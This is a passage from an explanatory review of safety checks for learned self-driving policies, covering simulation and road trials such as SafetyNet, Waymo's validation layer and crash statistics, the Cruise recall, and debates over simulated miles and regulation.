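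Tests on generated traffic are good at finding weaknesses but can't provide a crash rate by themselves. If a generator makes dangerous lane changes 100 times as common as in real traffic, each resulting crash should count as a hundredth of a crash. Engineers can apply this correction only if they know how common those lane changes are where the car will drive, and they usually don't know this for a new city. Some generated crashes are also unavoidable. About a fifth of the Gigaflow policy's recorded infractions in CARLA came from pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road and didn't react to the car's attempt to avoid them.

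### Self-play with and without a check

Few studies directly compare broad self-play with explicit constraints. The closest is by Distelzweig and colleagues, who combined their self-play policy with the rule-based planner. The planner generates 15 possible paths and simulates each for four seconds, assuming that all other road users keep their speed and direction. It follows the best path unless every one leads to a collision, leaves the road or makes no progress. In that case, the self-play policy proposes several actions, and the system simulates each for one second and takes the best.

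The table shows average scores on the 1,000 difficult scenes. A drive scores zero if the car causes a crash, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal.

| Other traffic | Rules only | Self-play only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 29 | 59 | 74 |
| Rule-based cars | 24 | 45 | 57 |
| Cars that imitate recorded drivers | 30 | 47 | 63 |
| Replayed recordings | 21 | 37 | 52 |
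| Aggressive self-play drivers | 21 | 46 | 53 |
| Cautious self-play drivers | 8 | 40 | 39 |

The combination did best with every kind of traffic except the cautious drivers, where the difference from self-play alone is well within the spread between training runs. The check didn't remove the effect of distribution shift. When the traffic changed from copies of the policy to replayed recordings, the score dropped from 59 to 37 for the policy alone and from 74 to 52 for the combination.

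The check works like a safety layer, but it gives no guarantee because it assumes that other drivers keep a constant speed and direction for four seconds, and they don't. A reachability check would cover far more of what they might do, but it would also make the driving more cautious. Caution already hurt the rules-only planner, which did worst among cautious drivers. They kept giving way and blocking its path while it waited for them to move.

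## Evidence from vehicles on public roads

On a public road, a safety layer has to work with real sensors and delays, and with drivers who don't behave as a simulator's model predicts. Researchers have published few trials of a learned policy on a full-size vehicle, and those trials covered short distances. Commercial fleets have driven far greater distances, but the companies reveal little about the safety checks in their vehicles.

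### A rule-based check in San Francisco

The most informative research trial comes from Woven Planet, a Toyota company. In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) trained a planner to imitate 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. A separate, non-learned component checks whether the car can physically follow each path the planner proposes, whether the path breaks traffic rules (by running a red light, for example), and whether it comes too close to the predicted positions of other road users.

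If a path fails, the component generates alternatives that hold a speed, keep a distance or make an emergency stop. It discards those that fail the same tests and follows the remaining one closest to the planner's proposal. This is action projection, added after training, with a short list of candidates.

Vitelli and colleagues first tested the system in simulation on 80 hours of recordings that the planner hadn't trained on. The other vehicles kept to their recorded paths but could brake.

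| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | Planner with check |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Falling well behind the recorded driver | 213.9 | 277.0 |

A "collision" here includes coming within 5 centimetres of the road's edge. If the recorded car averaged 15 miles per hour, the test covered about 1,200 miles, and the rate of 4.6 comes from only five or six collisions. The drop from 91.5 is still far too large to be due to chance. Planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving also had few collisions with the check on, which is good evidence that the check provides most of the safety.

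The road trial covered a little over 150 miles in downtown San Francisco, with safety drivers on board. The car merged, gave way to pedestrians and steered around parked cars. The check was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. Vitelli and colleagues don't report how often the safety drivers took over, so the trial shows that the combination can drive in a busy city but provides little evidence about its crash rate. Even at the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, a car would complete 150 miles without a collision about half the time.

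The paper says the check offers safety guarantees, but these are weaker than Wang and Althoff's. The check compares the path with where a prediction module expects other road users to be, instead of everywhere they could be. It also doesn't require the path to end in a state from which the car can stay safe. In one simulated failure, the planner had brought the car close to the centre line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The path had passed the check, but the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance.

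### Learned policies behind a default driver

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021) reversed this arrangement in *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*. A rule-based policy drives by default, and the learned policy takes over only when the rules seem to be working poorly and confidence in the learned policy is high.

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) published a later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, titled *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*. They aimed to guarantee that further training never makes the car's driving worse. They report that their system matched or outperformed the default policy at every stage, in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, and they demonstrated it at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics. The abstract gives no distance or number of takeovers. Tsinghua University, where part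 of the team works, said large-scale tests on open roads were still to come.

This guarantee compares the car with its default policy, so the car may still be unsafe if that policy is. Confidence based on driving data is also more reliable for common events than for rare ones. Suppose the default policy crashes once in 100,000 kilometres and the learned policy has driven 10,000 kilometres without a crash. By the 3/*n* rule, the learned policy could still crash up to 30 times as often as the default. A tighter bound from the same distance requires data on more frequent events, such as near-misses, or assumptions about how crashes happen.

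### An adjustable limit on a test track

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving*, tried to make a safety layer less cautious by adjusting its limit to the situation. A network outputs a risk score between 0 and 100%, and the layer converts it into the time *T* within which the car must restore a safe distance. Low risk allows four seconds and high risk only half a second. (The printed formula for the score runs the wrong way and would give calm situations the highest risk.)

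For a vehicle ahead, the highest permitted acceleration is

*a* = 2 · (gap − safe distance + *T* · Δ*v*)/*T*²

where Δ*v* is the other vehicle's speed minus the car's own. The safe distance in metres equals the car's speed in km/h. Suppose the car is travelling at 12 m/s, 40 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s. The safe distance is 43 metres. With *T* = 4, the car must brake at 1.4 m/s². With *T* = 2, it must brake at 3.6 m/s², which is more than the 2 m/s² allowed by the experiment's own settings. The formula also assumes that the other vehicle keeps its speed, so the limit isn't a worst-case bound.

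On a simulated three-lane road with dense traffic, the policy with the adjustable layer had no collisions during or after training, while ordinary SAC crashed in 49.7% of training drives and 27.5% of later ones. The advantage over a layer with a fixed *T* was much smaller. During training, the adjustable layer intervened 2.7% of the time, compared with 5.3% to 6.2% for four fixed settings. After training, it intervened 2.2% of the time, compared with 2.3% to 3.3% for the fixed settings, none of which led to a crash either. The average speed was 12.7 m/s with the adjustable layer and 12.5 m/s with the best fixed setting.

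Yang and colleagues then ran the policy on a real car at a closed site in Shanghai with 430 metres of test road. The surrounding traffic existed only in a simulator connected to the car. This tests whether the policy can steer and brake a real vehicle, but the car did not have to detect real traffic, and no real drivers reacted to it. Yang and colleagues do not report the total distance driven or the number of human takeovers.

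Methods that learn from takeovers have even less evidence from public roads. *From Learning to Mastery* trained a policy directly on a real unmanned ground vehicle, with a person ready to intervene, and reports that the vehicle learned to drive within a practical training time. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed a system for unfamiliar situations after training. It calls in an expert when predicted danger and uncertainty exceed a threshold, and it lowers this threshold when its recent predictions have been poor. They tested it in simulators and on recorded Waymo scenes, but their real-world tests used a mobile robot. None of these trials measures how often a policy that learns with an expert ready to take over would crash in ordinary traffic.

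### Runtime checks in commercial vehicles

Waymo's robotaxis operate at Level 4 automation, meaning they drive themselves within a defined area and need no person ready to take over. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a learned generative model produces trajectories, and a separate onboard validation layer verifies them.

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. The company also calls the layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques, so the check probably isn't purely rule-based like SafetyNet's.

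Neither document contains a proof or gives the thresholds, the assumed limits on other road users, the fallback manoeuvre or the share of proposals that the layer rejects. A "hard backstop" may mean only that the driver model can't override the layer, which is a much weaker claim than a hard guarantee in Krasowski and colleagues' sense.

It is also unclear how independent the layer is. In the 2025 description, one decoder predicts other road users' behaviour, generates the car's trajectories and outputs signals for validating them. If the layer relies on those signals, a decoder error could produce a dangerous path and also make it look safe. Cameras, lidar and radar give the car several chances to detect a cyclist, but this helps the layer only if it receives the detection.

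Waymo presents the layer as a reason to distrust systems in which a single network turns camera images directly into steering. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate. That is a sound argument for some kind of check, though Waymo is also criticising its competitors' designs.

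Nvidia's case is less clear. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that chief executive Jensen Huang listed a "policy and safety evaluator" as part of the company's driving system, alongside a learned model and classical software. The report doesn't explain what the evaluator tests or what happens when a proposal fails. Nvidia says its software is suitable for everything from "Level 2++" to Level 4, and the version for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA is Level 2++. The pluses are a marketing addition to Level 2, which requires a person to supervise the car at all times, so the driver is still the guardian.

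Mobileye's researchers published the RSS rules, but readers can't tell from them which checks a particular car runs or what values it uses for braking and response time.

### Crash rates of a driverless fleet

Waymo's fleet has driven far enough for its crashes to be compared with those of human drivers, and Waymo publishes the comparison for surface streets on its website. The fleet's crash counts come from reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (Waymo, 2025), whose Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems.

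Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, reports figures up to March 2026. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had 45 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths than Waymo, 306 more in which an airbag deployed and 707 more with any injury. Dividing each difference by the percentage reduction gives the number of crashes expected of human drivers, and subtracting the difference from that number gives Waymo's. The table shows the results for these three outcomes and for injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The figures for these road users are those listed by Waymo and may cover a slightly different distance.

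| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 48 | 3 | 94% | 82–99% |
| Airbag deployed | 373 | 67 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Any injury | 862 | 155 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian, with injury | 94 | 6 or 7 | 93% | 85–98% |
| Cyclist, with injury | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist, with injury | 44 | 8 | 82% | 64–92% |

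The intervals come from these counts and cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes. They leave out the uncertainty in the human benchmark, but a moderate error there wouldn't change the conclusion. If the true number of human injury crashes were half the benchmark, Waymo would still have had 64% fewer than human drivers.

Waymo says the counts include crashes regardless of fault. This avoids a weakness of the replay tests, because a car that brakes for no reason and is hit from behind still adds to the total.

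Waymo's cars are newer than the average American car, but this explains very little of the difference in insurance claims between Waymo and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Claims for bodily injury were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance. For property damage, the reductions were 88% and 86%.

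The reduction has also been stable as mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two earlier comparisons by Kusano and colleagues. The 2024 comparison covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury, close to the 82% at 220 million miles. The second, a 2025 journal study, covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. Collisions between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction, and injury crashes involving only the Waymo car were also significantly rarer.

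*Where ADS Crashes Differ* studies the mix of crash types once a crash has occurred, so a crash type's share can rise even when the number of such crashes falls. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes, 20 of them rear-end collisions, and a driverless fleet has 20 crashes over the same distance, eight of them rear-end. The fleet's rear-end share is twice as high, at 40% rather than 20%, but it has fewer than half as many rear-end collisions.

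Deaths are too rare to measure with the same precision. The most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't give a death rate. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark of 275 million miles applies to a fleet that has had no deaths and hasn't changed its software. Waymo drives more than four million miles a week and should have passed that distance around July 2026, but it has updated its software many times along the way.

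### A new city

Waymo's results in Atlanta offer some evidence on transfer, because the company says the city has its own road layouts and traffic patterns. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo's figures for 5.4 million miles there, which show 94% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment and 86% fewer with an injury. Both reductions are statistically significant.

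This is better evidence of transfer than any simulator test, because the other drivers are real and react to the car. But it is still limited for the worst crashes. An average human driver would be expected to have about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance, and would have none about 30% of the time.

Traffic in Atlanta also wasn't entirely unseen, because Waymo uses detailed maps to prepare a service area before it carries its first passengers there. The result supports careful expansion into a new city, but it doesn't show how the same car would drive in a city Waymo hadn't mapped.

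### How much of this is due to the safety layer

Waymo's crash record reflects the combined effect of the sensors, the maps, the learned driver, the validation layer and the choice of where and when to operate. Waymo has no comparison fleet that drives the same streets with the validation layer switched off, and running one would be hard to justify. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published totals how many crashes the layer has prevented, if any.

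A company could estimate the layer's contribution from its logs by simulating what would have happened if the car had followed each rejected trajectory, as Vitelli and colleagues did when they ran their planner without the check. The estimate would depend on how realistically the simulated drivers react, but it would at least separate frequent harmless corrections from prevented crashes. Waymo hasn't published such an analysis.

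The record is therefore strong evidence about Waymo's whole system in its operating area, but it provides little evidence about safety layers in general. Another company can't expect an 82% reduction just because its car also has a validation layer.

### A danger that began after the crash

Collision checks are not designed to prevent every kind of failure. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month. According to its recall report, the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the vehicle pull over instead of staying where it was.

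The system had no record of the person underneath the car. Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback manoeuvre, and a check of the space ahead could well have approved it. Safety proofs assume that the car starts in a safe state. This is no longer true after a collision, so engineers have to specify and test post-collision behaviour separately.

Counts of human injuries or deployed airbags wouldn't include incidents in which a car kills a pet. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) links Waymo's disclosure of its architecture to several such incidents involving its cars.

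### Simulated miles and test coverage

Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on model checking, thinks the industry lacks a scientific method for showing that a robotaxi is safe. In *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, an interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Xiao (2026) asked him about an American company's claim of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. Sifakis called the claim technically meaningless. He argued that simulated miles must correspond to real ones and that the company must state the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration.

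A simple calculation supports him. If 10 billion simulated miles counted like real ones, the 3/*n* rule would put the accident rate below 0.3 per billion miles, about a thirty-sixth of the American road death rate alone. A simulator is not enough evidence for such a low rate, because the result depends entirely on what the simulated drivers do. The Gigaflow policy, for example, had a far better record among copies of itself than in Waymax.

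Sifakis's deeper objection is that nobody has established *coverage criteria* for autonomous vehicles. These are rules for deciding whether a set of tests includes every relevant kind of danger. Engineers have them for conventional software, where they can require, for example, that the tests execute every branch of a program. Without such criteria for autonomous vehicles, he says, there is no scientific basis for declaring a robotaxi safe.

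He suggests dividing driving into about 15 manoeuvres, verifying each one, and then verifying their combinations. Verifying the combinations is much harder, because 15 manoeuvres give 225 ordered pairs and 3,375 sequences of three, even before accounting for variation in weather, road layout or other people's behaviour.

Waymo partly agrees with him about simulation. In its 2026 article, it argues that nothing can replace miles driven without a human in the car, because simulators and supervising drivers can hide problems. It still simulates tens of billions of miles, mainly to find and test rare events. The other vehicles in these simulations react instead of replaying recordings. Waymo's case for safety combines these tests with crash data and expert judgement.

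Unlike simulated miles, real miles also include situations in proportion to how often they occur in traffic. If a particular situation hasn't come up in 220 million miles, it probably occurs less than once in 73 million miles in that area, even if the company never thought of it. However, there may be a great many such situations, and together they could be fairly common. Their frequencies also differ between cities, and any software update can change how the car responds to them.

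Sifakis's objection is therefore strong against treating simulated mileage as proof of safety, but weaker against a large comparison of real injuries. Such a comparison can show that a fleet injured fewer people than human drivers would have, even without a complete list of dangers. Coverage matters more for predicting how a new version will behave before it has driven as many miles. Conventional coverage criteria wouldn't fully settle that question, because a program can pass tests of every branch and still fail on an untested input.

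Sifakis has a stake in the debate because he has been chief scientific adviser to the AI innovation centre of Caocao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company, since June 2026. Caocao plans to expand its robotaxi fleet from around a hundred vehicles to 100,000 by 2030. It is using his approach for passenger pick-up and drop-off, a small enough part of driving to test piece by piece.

### Rules on safety evidence

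Regulators differ in whether they ask for evidence before or after a vehicle goes into service. Sifakis contrasts the United States, where manufacturers mostly publish their own statistics, with China, which writes rules and tests whether vehicles comply. He expects the Chinese approach to slow development but be an advantage in the long run.

In August 2026, China published GB 44721—2026, a mandatory national standard for automated driving that takes effect on 1 July 2027. A draft revision of the road traffic safety law, submitted for deliberation the same month, includes for the first time a chapter specifically about autonomous vehicles. Xiao reports that the draft would make the manufacturer or importer answer for traffic violations committed while the system is active. That gives companies a reason to check compliance with traffic rules as well as collisions.

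In the United States, NHTSA's crash reporting order produces evidence only once vehicles are on the road. The reports can be used to compare fleets, but they don't show whether a safety layer rejected the car's path, accepted it or failed to detect the danger. NHTSA can also investigate defects and oversee recalls, as it did with Cruise.

UN Regulation No. 157, which has applied to automated lane keeping since 2021, requires that an active system not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Like legal safety, this requirement doesn't hold the system responsible for every crash. It also leaves engineers with the same difficulty as the proofs do, because someone has to decide which actions by other drivers are foreseeable.

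Waymo has asked American regulators to base their approach on a *safety case*, which Waymo (2023) defines as a formal explanation of how a company determines that its system is safe enough to drive without a human. It describes the system, the methods used to develop it, the measures used to validate it and the results. A safety case could contain both a proof about the runtime check and crash statistics for the whole vehicle. Outsiders could judge the proof only if the company disclosed the assumptions behind it, such as how hard the car ahead will brake.
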